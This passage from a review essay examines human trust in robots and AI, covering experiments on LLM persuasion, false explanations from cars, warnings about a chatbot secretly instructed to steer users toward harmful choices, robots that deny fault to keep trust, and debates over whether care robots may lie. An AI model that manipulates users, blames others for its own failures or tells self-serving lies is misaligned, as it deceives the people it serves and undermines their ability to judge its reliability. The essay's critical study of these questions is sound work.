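The fourth experiment compared an LLM with other participants acting as advisers. The LLM persuaded people 83% of the time and the human advisers 65%. On the last question, human advisers succeeded 33% of the time when arguing for something false and 65% when arguing for something true. The LLM's gap was smaller, at 63% for false claims and 78% for true ones, and was not statistically significant. An LLM may therefore lack some of the awkwardness that exposes human liars, though the experiment did not clearly establish a difference between the LLM and the humans.

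All these advisers argued about quiz questions and did not explain their own actions. The lack of feedback is likely to be worse for a robot's explanations. A quiz has an answer key, but nobody tells the woman in the invented example whether her robot's reasons were real.

### Errors that people can see

Passengers in automated cars, by contrast, can check the car's explanations by looking at the road. Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024), in *What Did My Car Say?*, showed 232 people short videos of a simulated car dealing with pedestrians, cyclists, flat tyres and erratic drivers. The car explained its actions in speech and in text on the dashboard. Each person saw the same events with a correct explanation, with one that gave the right action but the wrong reason, and with one that got both wrong. The car drove the same way each time, always safely and lawfully.

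| What the car said when it braked for a pedestrian | Comfort relying on it (0 to 10) | Confidence in its driving (0 to 10) | Would rely on it instead of taking control |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road." | 4.6 | 5.2 | 37% |
| "Braking, a cyclist is crossing the road." | 3.5 | 3.7 | 24% |
| "Merging right, a cyclist is crossing the road." | 2.7 | 2.8 | 16% |

The sentences are examples, and the figures are averages across 24 situations. Confidence fell further if the car claimed to be doing something that would have caused an accident.

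Kaufman and colleagues found it surprising that incorrect explanations lowered people's opinion of the car's driving, even though the driving was identical. The reaction may be sensible, because a car that reports a cyclist where there is a pedestrian may have misidentified the pedestrian, and might brake too late next time. But if the car recognised the pedestrian and the error came from a separate language program, its driving is as safe as before and the passenger now trusts it too little. The passenger cannot tell whether the fault is in the car's perception or only in its explanation. The study's design also made errors easy to spot, since people saw each event three times with different explanations, which would never happen on a real journey.

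Two studies of other on-screen systems had similar results. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) found that people underestimated an image-recognition system's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. In *Why Would You Suggest That?* (2024), people trusted a language model's answers whatever kind of explanation came with them, but false explanations lowered their trust when they could compare several answers. Bad explanations seem to persuade people most when they have nothing to check them against.

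### From screens to robots

Apart from the photocopier studies, every experiment so far in this section used a screen, including the one about cars. *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words* (2023) comes closer to robots, with a simulated robot teammate that searched buildings for threats. Some versions had a faulty camera that could not detect visible dangers. Such a robot could truthfully report that its sensors had found no weapons, and its teammate might then enter a dangerous building. The type of explanation affected how much people trusted the robot, how often they followed its advice and how many correct decisions they made.

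None of these experiments had a physically present robot give people a false reason for its own behaviour. Mazzola and colleagues consider it an open question how to manage this risk in robots that use LLMs. The driving experiment described earlier hints that physical presence may matter, because the robot's lie about police worked more often on people who met it than on those who took part online. But few people took part in person, and the lie was about the road, not the robot's reasons for its behaviour.

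A robot's body might make its explanations more persuasive, but it also lets people check some of them. Someone who hears a robot say it is turning left can see whether it does. This helps with errors like the simulated car's, which were false statements about visible things. It would not help the woman check her robot's reason for taking the garden corridor. If she measured both corridors, she would find that the garden one really is shorter, and would probably believe the explanation more firmly.

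## When do explanations and disclosures lower trust, or fail to correct it?

Suppose the care company warns the woman in the invented example that the sensor on her pillbox sometimes jams. She used to rely on the robot's reports about her pills, but now she checks the box first. The warning has worked, because her trust fell in response to a real fault. But if she also loses trust in the robot's fall alarm, which has never failed, the warning has caused undertrust. After a fall, she might then try to crawl to the telephone instead of calling the robot.

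A questionnaire about how much she trusts the robot would show a drop in both cases. Researchers can tell the cases apart only if they know how much trust the system deserved, and several experiments on transparency don't establish that.

### A warning about a real fault

Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, tested warnings about a chatbot that deserved distrust. They had 488 people ask an LLM for advice on everyday matters such as managing money. The researchers had instructed the LLM to steer each person towards a harmful aim, such as risky financial decisions, without revealing that it had one. After the third reply, 238 of the participants began to see tags on replies that applied emotional, cognitive or social pressure. They could click to see the manipulative phrase, the tactic and the hidden incentive behind it.

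People who saw these warnings had much lower trust in the chatbot's good intentions, rating it 3.51 on average, compared with 5.02 among those who did not. This was a good result because the chatbot was manipulative. People who saw the warnings also moved only 3.3 points on a 100-point scale towards the belief the chatbot was promoting, compared with 15.3 points for those who did not. Ratings of the chatbot's ethics differed more between the groups than ratings of its capability, which is reasonable because a manipulative chatbot can still be very capable.

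The effect on trust in other systems is harder to judge. At the end, the researchers told both groups what the chatbot had been doing, and both groups then trusted AI assistants in general less than they had at the start. The belief that assistants have their users' interests at heart fell furthest among those who had seen the warnings. These people had learned that someone can set up a friendly chatbot to work against them, which is relevant to other assistants, but not whether this was true of the ones they use at home.

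The experiment also had no honest chatbot, so it can't show whether people would still accept good advice with such a display beside it. That matters because the display took its labels from the chatbot's own plan, which a real product could not normally see. When Smith and colleagues had another LLM look for manipulation in the text alone, it hardly agreed with two human judges, who agreed only moderately with each other. A product built on such a detector would probably also put warnings on honest replies, and people would trust the system less than it deserved.

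### Telling people that their partner is a machine

People may treat a robot or program worse when it discloses that it is a machine, even though the disclosure admits no fault. Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues tested this in *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (2019) using the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. The 698 participants played at least 50 rounds online with either a person or a bot. The researchers told about half of them the truth about their partner and the rest the opposite.

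The bot ran a learning algorithm that rewarded cooperation, forgave occasional lapses and punished long runs of betrayal. It drew slightly more cooperation than human partners, 46% against 41%. But people cooperated less with any partner they believed to be a bot. Disclosure lowered cooperation with the bot by about ten percentage points, which erased its advantage, and the prejudice persisted through 50 rounds. The researchers told another 190 people that players do better if they treat the bot as a human, but this made practically no difference.

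This looks like undertrust, since people who cooperated more with the bots also tended to earn more, but cooperation is not quite the same as trust. A player may be sure that the bot will cooperate and betray it anyway, because cheating a program hurts nobody. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues cite earlier evidence that people break promises to computers more easily than promises to humans. For such a player, the disclosure removed a reason to be considerate without changing their trust in the bot.

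Later work suggests the penalty depends on the setting. In *When Trust Collides* (2025), the effect of a partner's declared identity differed between men and women. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), people played in groups and saw only the group's combined actions. Labelling one member as an AI had no detectable effect, and a formal test ruled out any effect larger than 5% of what each player had to spend. Players may have cared less about the label because they could not tell which member had done what.

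The most relevant result for talking robots comes from *Playing Against the Machine* (2026). When people could exchange messages with an LLM before playing, they cooperated with it no less than with a human, and a single exchange was enough. Their most common strategy against the LLM was to cooperate regardless of what it did, whereas against a human it was to copy the partner's last move. The 2019 penalty may therefore overstate how much a robot loses by disclosing that it is a machine, though none of these partners had a body.

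### How much to explain

Some evidence suggests that telling people too much can also lower their trust. *How Much Information?* (Kizilcec, 2016) begins with an incident in a university class. Students complained that some teaching assistants marked more harshly than others, and calmed down when the instructor promised to correct the grades statistically. They were upset again when the instructor published the original and corrected grades side by side.

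Kizilcec tried the same three steps with 103 people taking an online course. Each had written an essay, graded it themselves and received a grade that an algorithm calculated from classmates' marks, correcting for harsh and lenient markers. The figures below are average trust in the grading, on a scale from 0 to 6.

| What the learner saw | Grade clearly lower than expected | Grade about as expected |
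|---|---|---|
| The grade only | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| The grade and an explanation of the method | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| The same, plus each classmate's mark and the corrections | 2.77 | 3.89 |

Explaining the method closed the gap in trust between disappointed and satisfied learners, but adding the marks reopened it. Kizilcec suggests that the marks may have confused people, or drawn their attention away from the fairness of the method and back to the disappointing grade. Confusion would have lowered the trust score directly, because one of its four questions asked how well people understood the grading. The explanation closed the gap partly because satisfied learners who read it gave lower ratings than those who saw only a grade, though with about 35 people in each condition, that difference may be due to chance.

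This experiment doesn't establish whether the lost trust was deserved, though people often cite it as a warning against too much transparency. Earlier research had found that corrections of this kind make classmates' grades more accurate, which suggests the loss was undeserved. But a learner who saw the algorithm lower a generous mark may have had a fair complaint about her own case. Kizilcec compared the grades with the learners' own estimates, not with an expert's, so we can't tell which learners were right to be suspicious. A company that showed less detail to keep trust high would also hide any mistakes the detail would have revealed.

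### After a refusal or a mistake

A good reason for refusing a request may take time to improve trust. *When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which 38 people played a firefighting computer game with a robot teammate. Halfway through, the player called the robot to a fire that needed both of them, and it declined. It told half the players only that it was busy, and told the others that it first had to help someone leave the building. The robot did have to help someone in both versions of the game, although the players could not see this.

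| Trust in the robot (1 to 10) | Before the refusal | Just after | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm busy" | 8.11 | 4.26 | 6.21 |
| Reason given | 7.95 | 4.74 | 7.89 |

The refusal lowered trust in the robot about as much with the explanation as without it, but trust recovered almost completely among players who had heard the reason. Webb and colleagues suggest that people react to the rejection first and weigh the reason later. Since the robot was rescuing someone, most of the initial drop was probably undertrust, though a player who needs help at once is right to conclude that this robot may not always come.

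The evidence that giving a reason helped trust recover is weaker than the table suggests. On a longer questionnaire given before and after the game, trust fell almost as much in the group that got a reason (5.8 points) as in the group that didn't (6.4 points). The comparison is also between a considerate answer and a curt one. Because the players never saw the person being rescued, a robot that had simply wandered off could presumably have regained their trust with the same sentence.

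The timing of an apology also seems to matter. In *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2015) had a robot guide people to a meeting room in an on-screen office. A fire alarm then sounded, and they had 30 seconds to get out. The robot was followed to an exit by 71% of people if it had taken them straight to the room, compared with 24% if it had taken them on a pointless detour. After a detour, an apology or a promise to do better made no significant difference if the robot gave it on reaching the room, but similar words during the alarm brought the share who followed it close to the 71% for the robot that had made no mistake.

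The researchers guess that a promise about "this time" is more convincing than one about a next time that may never come. The evidence that timing matters is stronger for promises than for apologies, since early and late apologies did not differ significantly. The analysis covered 319 people and left out the 29% who could not say afterwards what the robot had told them, so the messages would probably have less effect in practice.

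Robinette and colleagues conclude that a robot should wait to address its mistake until the person next has to decide whether to trust it. This is good advice for getting people to follow a robot but poor for keeping them informed. If the woman's robot detects at three o'clock that it misreported her two o'clock pill, she needs to know then, even if it isn't due to remind her about another pill until later.

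The content of the message also matters, but it need not be true. In the same experiment, the claim "This exit is closer" also persuaded people to follow the robot again, although its exit was about as far away as the nearest marked one. *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, by Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues, used a similar simulation in which a crowd ran the other way. When a robot that had already led people astray said nothing, only 12% followed it. This rose to 25% when it asked them to follow and gave only the empty reason "because I am a robot", and to 44% when it said it knew the closest exit. The increase from 12% to 25% could be due to chance, but the increase from 12% to 44% is unlikely to be. The two exits were again equally distant, so people were persuaded by a relevant claim that they had no time to check.

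A longer message, which described the emergency and how the robot found its way, persuaded no more people than the short one and slowed escape by about 7.5 seconds. Extra detail can therefore do harm in an emergency even if it doesn't affect trust.

A robot's apology may improve how people feel about an interaction more than it restores their belief that the robot is reliable. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), a robot failed at construction-style tasks and then apologised with facial and audio expressions. People felt better about the interaction, but their belief in the robot's reliability only partly recovered, and those aged 18 to 24 soon lost the trust they had regained. Participants were arguably right to remain cautious, because an apology is not evidence that the robot will work next time.

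### The reward for denying fault

Candour may not be the best way to keep people's trust. In *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues, 2025), people played an online game in which they repeatedly chose whether to let a hospital robot deliver medicine by itself or steer it by hand. The robot failed a quarter of the time when it worked alone. After each failure, it gave a short explanation, a long explanation that also described a remedy, an apology with a promise, or a denial that blamed something else, such as wrong information about the room.

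The researchers fitted a model in which a person's trust is always either high or low. Nobody can observe it directly, so the model infers it from the person's choices. It then estimates how likely trust is to change after each event:

P(trust next time | trust now, person's choice, outcome, robot's message)

| Message after a failure | Chance that high trust stays high | Chance that low trust becomes high |
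|---|---|---|
| Denial | 0.88 | 0 |
| Short explanation | 0.83 | 0 |
| Long explanation | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| Apology and promise | 0.67 | 0.04 |

The differences grow with repeated failures. Suppose someone with high trust sends a robot twice and sees it fail both times. If the robot denies fault each time, the chance that her trust is still high is 0.88 × 0.88, or 77%. If it gives a long explanation each time, she may keep her trust throughout (0.74 × 0.74) or lose it after the first failure and regain it after the second (0.26 × 0.10), for a total chance of 57%.

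A designer whose success depends on users' trust therefore has a reason to make the robot deny fault to people who trust it and save the full explanation for people who don't. Mangalindan and colleagues recognize this danger and advise against denial when the robot really is at fault. A truthful denial is unobjectionable, but users hear the same words whether the denial is true or false, and both count equally toward measured trust. The researchers plan to use their model to work out which message a robot should give at each moment. If software chose messages only to raise trust, it would pick the denial whether or not it was true.

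In the game, a successful delivery earned 50 points, a failed one lost 100, and steering by hand earned 30. Sending the robot therefore earned 0.75 × 50 − 0.25 × 100, or 12.5 points on average. Anyone who wanted points should have steered every time, unless the effort put them off. Losing trust was usually the right response, because people with high trust almost always sent the robot. The denials were thus best at preserving a habit that lowered people's scores.

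The exact figures deserve little weight because they come from only 16 people. Each delivery also had a robot with a different name, so nobody could notice that one particular robot always blamed someone else. The woman in the invented example would have years to notice, which might make denial less effective, or more effective if she blamed her own memory.

### When trust does not fall

People tend to blame the human's memory when a robot contradicts it. In *Who Should I Believe?*, Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues (2025) showed 176 people a video, filmed from the user's point of view, in which a healthcare robot says it is four o'clock and time for medicine. The user remembers the medicine being due at five. In one version the robot just repeats its information, and in the more transparent version it explains that its records show a change to the schedule from an iPad on the family's shared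 account.

Of those who chose one of the two times, 68% went with the robot. The share was 73% with the less transparent robot and 63% with the more transparent one, a difference that could be due to chance, and ratings of trust did not differ significantly either. The explanation did change what people thought had gone wrong. The share who blamed the user's memory fell from half to 22%, while the share who thought someone else had altered the information rose from 5% to 35%. But understanding the cause better did not always change the decision, since 46% of those who suspected a fault in the robot still followed it, as did 34% of those who suspected that someone had altered its information.

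Wang and colleagues call this overtrust. The term fits people who thought the robot was faulty and obeyed it anyway, but it fits the rest less well, because the video never shows which time was right and a written schedule is often more reliable than memory. The participants were also judging someone else's memory. A woman who clearly remembers her doctor saying "five" might defend that time more firmly, unless she already worries about her memory.

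Physical robots have kept people's trust after much plainer failures. Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes an experiment in which a robot guided 42 volunteers, mostly students, to a conference room. With some, it went into the wrong room and circled twice on the way. With others, it stopped, and an experimenter told them it had broken down. Then artificial smoke filled the hallway and set off an alarm. However badly the robot had performed, the volunteers followed it towards an unfamiliar exit at the back instead of leaving by the marked door they had used to enter. They questioned its directions only when it made obvious errors during the alarm, and even then some followed it towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

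This is the opposite of what happened in the simulations, where most people stopped following the robot after a single detour. The researchers suggest that participants under time pressure came to see the robot as an authority figure, though some students may also have assumed that a university would not put them in real danger. Wagner argues in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* that researchers should back up simulated evacuations with real robots in realistic conditions. So far, the findings about well-timed promises and the closest exit come only from simulations. If people will follow a visibly broken robot through smoke, it is more urgent to find a message that stops them, and none of these experiments tested one that the robot itself could give.

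In calmer conditions, people can learn from watching a physical robot. In *Impact of Explanation on Trust of a Novel Mobile Robot*, Rosenthal and Carter (2020) had 60 people play a computer game while a small robot called Cozmo drove across a large map beside them. The participants had to press a button if the robot entered certain squares. The experimenter told half of them that the robot was programmed to avoid those squares, but it actually followed a fixed path that entered one of those squares in two of the three trials.

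At first, people who had heard the explanation focused more on their game and less on the robot, even around the moments when it went wrong. By the third trial the difference had disappeared, apparently because everyone had seen how the robot behaved. These changes showed only in how people played, not in their questionnaire answers. Most trust scores in this field come from questionnaires, so they may miss similar changes in how closely people watch a robot.

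## May a robot lie to its user or withhold information?

Designers have reasons to let robots lie, and some of those reasons are kind. A lie can persuade people to follow a robot again after it makes a mistake, or make a hard task less frustrating. Philosophers and roboticists disagree about whether any of these reasons justifies lying.

### The case for permission

Bridewell and Isaac think some goals should outrank standing norms such as truthfulness. In a Gizmodo interview, Isaac imagines a murderer who demands that a robot tell him where his intended victim is. A robot that cannot lie can only stay silent, but one that can lie may send him the wrong way and save a life.

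The example of a robot that lies to a murderer is a good objection to a ban on all lying, but the robot is deceiving the murderer, not the person it serves. The example would support letting a home-care robot falsely tell a burglar that the police were coming, but it gives no reason to let the robot lie to the woman who lives there.

Isaac also defends everyday social lies. Someone who praises a colleague's haircut or feigns interest in his favourite team shows that she cares about him, and Isaac thinks this matters more than whether her words are true. He wants robots to do the same so that people accept them as part of the group. But her lie is harmless because her goodwill is real. If a robot has no goodwill, the same lie would also mislead the colleague about whether it cares about him.

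Bridewell and Isaac also argue that a robot has to understand deception to follow human conversation. If a caller tells a woman that her bank account is in danger, he may be lying or mistaken. To judge which, a robot has to represent what he believes and what he might gain. They point out that the robot may need to challenge a liar but educate someone who is mistaken. This is a strong case for robots that can recognise lies, but it doesn't show that robots should tell them, since a bank's fraud investigators can recognise lies without lying to customers.

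Bridewell adds that nobody has to believe what a robot tells them, since people weigh the source, context and content of what they hear. But the students who took quiz advice without feedback showed that people do this less reliably when they never learn whether they were right.

### When deception pays

Wagner and Arkin, in *Acting Deceptively*, give robots a test for deciding when a situation "warrants" deception. The robot must depend on the other party, meaning that the other's choice greatly affects how well the robot does, and their interests must conflict. In the running example, a military robot hides in the left-hand corridor of three and leaves muddy tracks leading to the centre one to mislead an enemy soldier.

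| Where the soldier searches | Robot's outcome | Soldier's real outcome | What he expects after seeing the tracks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | −10 | +10 | −10 |
| Centre | +10 | −10 | +10 |
| Right | +10 | −10 | −10 |

The soldier's choice makes a difference of 20 points to the robot, so the robot depends heavily on him. Whatever one gains the other loses, so their interests conflict completely. The tracks change only the outcomes he expects, not the real ones, and this leads him to go to the centre.

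The software scores each situation for dependence and for correspondence, which is 1 when the two sides' interests coincide and −1 when they are opposed. Wagner and Arkin set the thresholds so that a situation warrants deception if dependence is above 0.49 and correspondence is below −0.33. The prisoner's dilemma meets both conditions, with a dependence of 0.8 and a correspondence of −0.8. Two teammates who both do best by cooperating score 0.5 and 1.0, so deception is not warranted, because both benefit from the truth. To deceive, the robot must also have a false signal that will work.

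In a simulation, 19.1% of 1,000 random situations met the conditions for deception. Simulated agents that deceived in those situations did significantly better overall than agents that never deceived, even when the deception worked only 80% of the time.

Wagner and Arkin sometimes write "justified" where they mean that deception would benefit the deceiver. Their test would be perverse as moral advice, because harm to the other party increases the conflict and so counts in favour of deceiving them. Suppose a woman is deciding whether to cancel her robot's contract, which is poor value. The company depends on her choice and gains what she loses, so lying to her would pass the test. A lie told purely for her benefit would fail, because her interests and the robot's would coincide. In *Ethics of Robotic Deception*, Arkin takes no position on whether robot deception is justifiable, and warns that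 people may become unable to trust their own devices.

### Four criteria for health care

A moral test comes from Andreas Matthias's *Robot Lies in Health Care* (2015), which derives four criteria from an analysis of trust and autonomy. A deception that meets them is permissible, and in some cases it is even what morality recommends. Cox, Cheong and Ooi (2023), in *The use of deception in dementia-care robots*, summarise the criteria:

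1. The lie is always in the patient's best interests.
2. It increases the patient's autonomy, meaning the ability to make decisions and run one's own life.
3. It does not lead to harm.
4. The deception is transparent.

Suppose a robot falsely tells a man who is learning to sort his own pills that he is improving quickly. The praise serves his interests if it keeps him practising, and increases his autonomy if he learns to manage without a nurse. But if the robot tells him a wrongly filled compartment is correct, he may take the wrong dose. The third criterion therefore permits some flattery about his progress but no false reports about the pills.

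Requiring a robot to be transparent about its lies seems contradictory, since a lie that the user sees through does not deceive him. One way to resolve this is to require transparency about the practice of lying rather than about each lie. A user might know that his robot sometimes flatters him, or his doctor might be able to read everything it has told him. Both protect the user, but only the first lets him object.

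The summary does not require looking for an honest alternative, so a hospital could defend a helpful lie even when an equally helpful truth was available. In a thesis on the deception of patients by human carers, Abdool generally permits deception only if no other plausible option offers a better balance of benefit and harm. Abdool also counts the patient's mental capacity and the risk of serious distrust as constraints.

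### The case against, and the replies

A lie can take a decision away from someone without her noticing. If a robot falsely tells a woman that the lift is broken because its designers want her to exercise more, she chooses the stairs, but the designers have really made the decision. Matthias's criteria suggest the reply that some lies give people more control over their lives, as false praise might for a man learning to sort his own pills. Even so, the man never agreed to give up accurate information for encouragement, and he might have preferred honest criticism.

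A person with severe dementia may be unable to use the truth to make decisions, but dementia rarely removes the ability to make every decision at once. Someone who cannot manage her money may still know whether she wants to see her daughter, and a lie about her daughter interferes with that choice.

Another objection is that a robot that lies makes its user fail, through no fault of her own, in what Sparrow describes as a duty to see the world accurately. But a person who cannot retain the truth can hardly have a duty to believe it. Sparrow and Sparrow's later point that people want to be loved, not merely to believe they are, applies better here. The woman wants her daughter to phone. A robot that invents a call does not give her that, and may stop her from phoning her daughter herself.

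Sætra considers how repeated deception affects a society in which people normally expect the truth, not only the person deceived. People who trust and are then deceived learn to trust less, which can change a culture within a generation. Evolution may also play a part, much more slowly and even if nobody notices the deception. If robots exploit people who respond readily to social cues, those who respond less will be better off, and evolution may come to favour them. Sætra expects distrust of robots to spread to relations between people.

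On this view, even white lies have a drawback. If someone always says that his partner's outfit looks good, his partner can't rely on his opinion of outfits. Likewise, a robot that praises every meal the woman cooks cannot tell her anything useful about her cooking.

Defenders can cite experiments, which Sætra acknowledges, in which lies told for the hearer's benefit increased trust. Sætra also distinguishes trust in someone's goodwill from trust in their honesty, and a kind lie could strengthen one while weakening the other. The woman might be sure that her robot means well but doubt what it says about her pills, where trust in its honesty matters more.

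The evolutionary mechanism is speculative, and lies told to people in their eighties would hardly affect who has children. The effect of learning is more plausible. In an experiment described earlier, people who discovered that one chatbot had manipulated them trusted AI assistants in general less. This is some evidence that distrust of one machine extends to other machines, but not that it extends to people. Sætra calls for research on the question.

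The number of people affected also distinguishes a robot's lie from a nurse's. A nurse who tells a comforting lie deceives one patient and can see how he reacts. One design decision can make a robot tell the same lie in every home that has one. If a company has 10,000 robots, each tells one comforting lie a day, and the software misjudges 1% of the situations, the robots wrongly deceive 100 people a day. Nurses misjudge situations too, but their mistakes differ from one nurse to another, and a colleague may notice them.

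One advantage of central control is that a company can correct a bad rule in all its robots at once and keep a record of what they said. The records protect users only if someone outside the company can read them. Cox and colleagues suggest that such a company may need stricter oversight and face a greater risk of lawsuits. Therapeutic lies, which carers tell for a patient's benefit, tend to work less well each time, so carers have to think of new ones. A robot that was free to make up new lies would tell lies that nobody at the company had approved.

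### Lying, misleading, withholding and emphasis

A robot can avoid telling someone a painful truth in several ways. Suppose a man's robot has received his scan results from the hospital, and he asks how bad they are. The scan shows that his cancer has spread, and about three in ten people with this result live another five years.

| What the robot does | Its answer |
|---|---|
| Lies | "The scan was clear." |
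| Misleads with a true statement | "Some people with this result live for decades." |
| Withholds | "The doctor will ring you on Thursday." |
| Chooses what to stress | "There is a treatment that helps many people. The cancer has spread, and about three in ten people live five more years." |

The remark about people who live for decades is true, but the patient will probably conclude that his chances are good. The promise of a call deceives him only if he takes it to mean that nothing is wrong. The last answer softens the news by mentioning the treatment first, but it still tells him what he asked to know.

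Meyers (2021), in *Deception and the Clinical Ethicist*, builds on Sissela Bok's work to argue that there is no basic moral difference between lies of omission and lies of commission. Abram Brummett and Erica Salter think that a spoken lie needs more justification than an omission. *Justifying Clinical Deception* disputes this but accepts their view that the burden of proof always falls on the deceiver, because honesty is the default duty.

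Meyers's position is convincing when the speaker's aim and the resulting belief really are the same. If the man wrongly thinks he has decades to live, he may put off making a will, and it makes no difference to his family whether he got that idea from a false sentence or a misleading one. Withholding often seems more innocent because it usually produces a different belief. A man waiting for Thursday's call knows he hasn't heard everything and can ring the hospital today, while a man who has been told the scan was clear has no reason to ring.

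Another difference is that a speaker can avoid all lies but cannot pass on every fact, so a duty to inform needs limits that a duty not to lie does not. Those limits excuse a robot that leaves out the name of the scanner, but not one that leaves out the spread of the cancer so that the man will think he is well.

The distinctions also affect what an outsider can check. An inspector with the robot's records could find the false statement about the scan by comparing it with the hospital's letter. To decide whether the remark about decades was misleading, the inspector would have to judge what the man was likely to infer from it. If the rules forbade only false statements, a company could switch to true but misleading ones, such as the invented robot's answer that its eyes are only painted.

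### A widow who asks for her husband

A woman with dementia asks her robot when her husband, who died six years ago, will be home. Human carers sometimes answer such questions with a therapeutic lie. In an example from Cox and colleagues, a carer tells a person asking for a dead parent that "they'll come tomorrow".

Advice to human carers depends on the stage of the disease. In the early stages, carers are encouraged to remind people of the date, their age and their important relationships. Later, such reminders can cause distress, and a widow who forgets each conversation may learn of her spouse's death anew every time. On average, readers in the earlier survey approved of a similar lie.

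Under Matthias's criteria, the lie may be in her best interests, but it is hard to see how it increases her autonomy. It may also cause harm, because a woman who thinks her husband is coming may wait for him in the cold or refuse to go to bed. Her doctor and family can know about the lie, but she cannot. On a strict reading, the criteria forbid it even though it resembles the lies they seem meant to allow. On a looser reading, a lie must only avoid reducing the person's autonomy, so some lies to people with severe dementia would be allowed.

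Instead of lying, the robot can first say, "You're thinking about Tom. How did you two meet?" and show her a photograph. This withholds the fact that he is dead and can still deceive her, because it may sustain her belief that he is alive. But it doesn't tell her that he is coming, and she may be content to talk about him. Cox and colleagues report that researchers in Norwegian nursing homes classed such diversion as "informal restraint", together with white lies, persuasion, offers and threats. Diversion overrides a resident's wishes when a carer uses photographs to distract her from a wash she is resisting, but not when it is a conversation about Tom that she is free to end.

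Carers tell some therapeutic lies to save the time an explanation would take, and Cox and colleagues find deception harder to defend when it is due to a lack of resources. A robot has less of this excuse, since it can have the same conversation twenty times in an evening. But it is worse placed than a carer to judge how far a user's dementia has advanced and whether she can bear the truth that night. If it misjudges, it may lie to someone who is able to grieve. A reasonable rule would therefore be for the robot to try distracting her first, and to lie directly only when people who know her have decided that the truth repeatedly hurts her and distraction has failed.

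### A patient who asks about a test result

The man with the scan can understand the answer and needs it. He may have to choose between treatments, settle his affairs or decide whether to travel while he can.

*Algorithms for the Greater Good!* (2018) describes an older medical tradition in which doctors treated the truth like a drug, to be given only in suitable doses, partly because bad news may demoralise patients and slow their recovery. The paper also raises the problem of consent. A patient who wrongly believes that his scan was clear cannot meaningfully agree to chemotherapy or refuse it.

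The robot can leave the news to a doctor, who can answer questions about treatment and notice if the patient stops listening. It could say, "I have the result, but I've been told to let the doctor explain it. Shall I ring her now?" The patient then knows that the result is being withheld and how to get it. "I don't have the result yet" would delay the news just as well, but it would be a lie told only to avoid an awkward moment. He may guess from the open refusal that the news is bad, which is a reason to arrange the call quickly, before he spends a night worrying.

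### A robot that exaggerates a fire

A robot in an office building might detect smoke two floors down and, because people are still finishing their emails, falsely announce that the fire has reached their floor. Isaac and Bridewell's argument is strongest in this case, because the lie is meant to save lives and people need to believe it for only a few minutes. Wagner and Arkin's test would reject the lie, since the robot and the workers both want everyone to get out. This is another sign that the test can't be used to tell which lies are kind.

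The false belief can also put people in danger. If a man who uses a wheelchair thinks the fire is on his floor, he may try the stairs instead of waiting in a safe area. Others may rush and fall, or leave without checking on a colleague.

Sætra's point about learning applies too, because the workers will find out afterwards where the fire was. Suppose that an honest warning gets 80 people in 100 to leave promptly at every alarm. An exaggerated warning gets 95 to leave promptly at the first alarm, but only 60 at the next, once people know about the exaggeration. Over the two alarms, the honest robot gets 160 prompt departures and the dishonest one 155. These figures are invented, and with a smaller loss of trust the exaggeration would get more. But a lie that would be right on one occasion may still be a bad rule for a machine that will face many alarms.

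The robot can also convey urgency without lying by saying, "There is smoke in the building. It can spread fast. Leave now." A lie would be easiest to justify if a person had heard this, still refused to move and was about to be trapped. A firefighter might be right to lie to that person. But a designer who lets a robot do the same has to trust it to distinguish that situation from ordinary reluctance.

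### Consent in advance

A company might try to meet these objections by asking permission. While she is well, the woman in the invented example could sign a form that lets her robot tell her comforting lies if she later develops dementia. Letting her decide seems to respect her autonomy.

*Knowledge Isn't Power*, by computer scientists and legal scholars at the University of Manitoba, explains why such a form may not amount to informed consent. Having the information is not enough, because a person must also understand what she is agreeing to. A patient may agree to a "tissue removal" without realising that the surgeon will take out a whole organ. A robot's abilities are similarly hard to understand.

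The user may also have little choice, because many companies offer take-it-or-leave-it contracts with terms that increasingly protect the company. The paper's example is a parent who needs a robot for an autistic child and must accept everything in the contract or do without.

Knowing that they can stop does not always protect people from social pressure either. In an experiment that the paper describes, people doing a dull task knew they could quit at any time. When they tried to, a robot urged them to go on, and almost half obeyed. Some said they obeyed because they thought the robot could not respond to anything unexpected.

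The paper compares robot makers with businesses that sell alcohol. Customers choose to drink, but the law still requires the business to take steps to keep them safe, because the business profits from something that weakens their judgement. By analogy, a company whose robots make people less wary would owe them some protection, regardless of what they had signed.

If the woman consents to her robot inventing phone calls and remembers doing so, she will wonder whether each reported call took place, and the lie will lose much of its comfort. If she forgets, the lie may comfort her, but she can no longer withdraw her consent because she does not know she gave it. Her daughter could withdraw it for her, but the robot may be covering up the daughter's own failure to call.

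Consent justifies withholding information better than it justifies lying. If a user tells her robot not to mention test results unless she asks, she knows what kind of information she is missing and can get it by asking. Consent also justifies bluffing in a game when she has asked the robot to bluff. In both cases she understands the limits of what she agreed to and does not have to wonder whether to believe the other things the robot says.

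### What the public accepts

In *To Deceive or Not to Deceive*, Melo Cruz, Chen and colleagues at Georgia Tech and Penn State asked Americans which lies they would allow. They ran three online surveys of 100 people each in 2023 and kept 86, 82 and 78 responses. One survey described a human deceiver, another described a robot deceiver, and the last added videos of the robot to most of the descriptions.

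In the risky situations, an instructor gave false encouragement to a 70-year-old learning to sort pills, or promised to catch a child jumping into a swimming pool but did not intend to. In the safer ones, someone playing the board game Connect 4 let a child or an older adult win. The table shows the share of answers that accepted deception.

| Situation | Human deceiver | Robot, text only | Robot, with video |
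|---|---|---|---|
| Older adult sorting pills | 24% | 14% | 23% |
| Child learning to swim | 29% | 18% | 33% (no video) |
| Older adult playing a game | 62% | 60% | 52% |
| Child playing a game | 71% | 51% | 51% |

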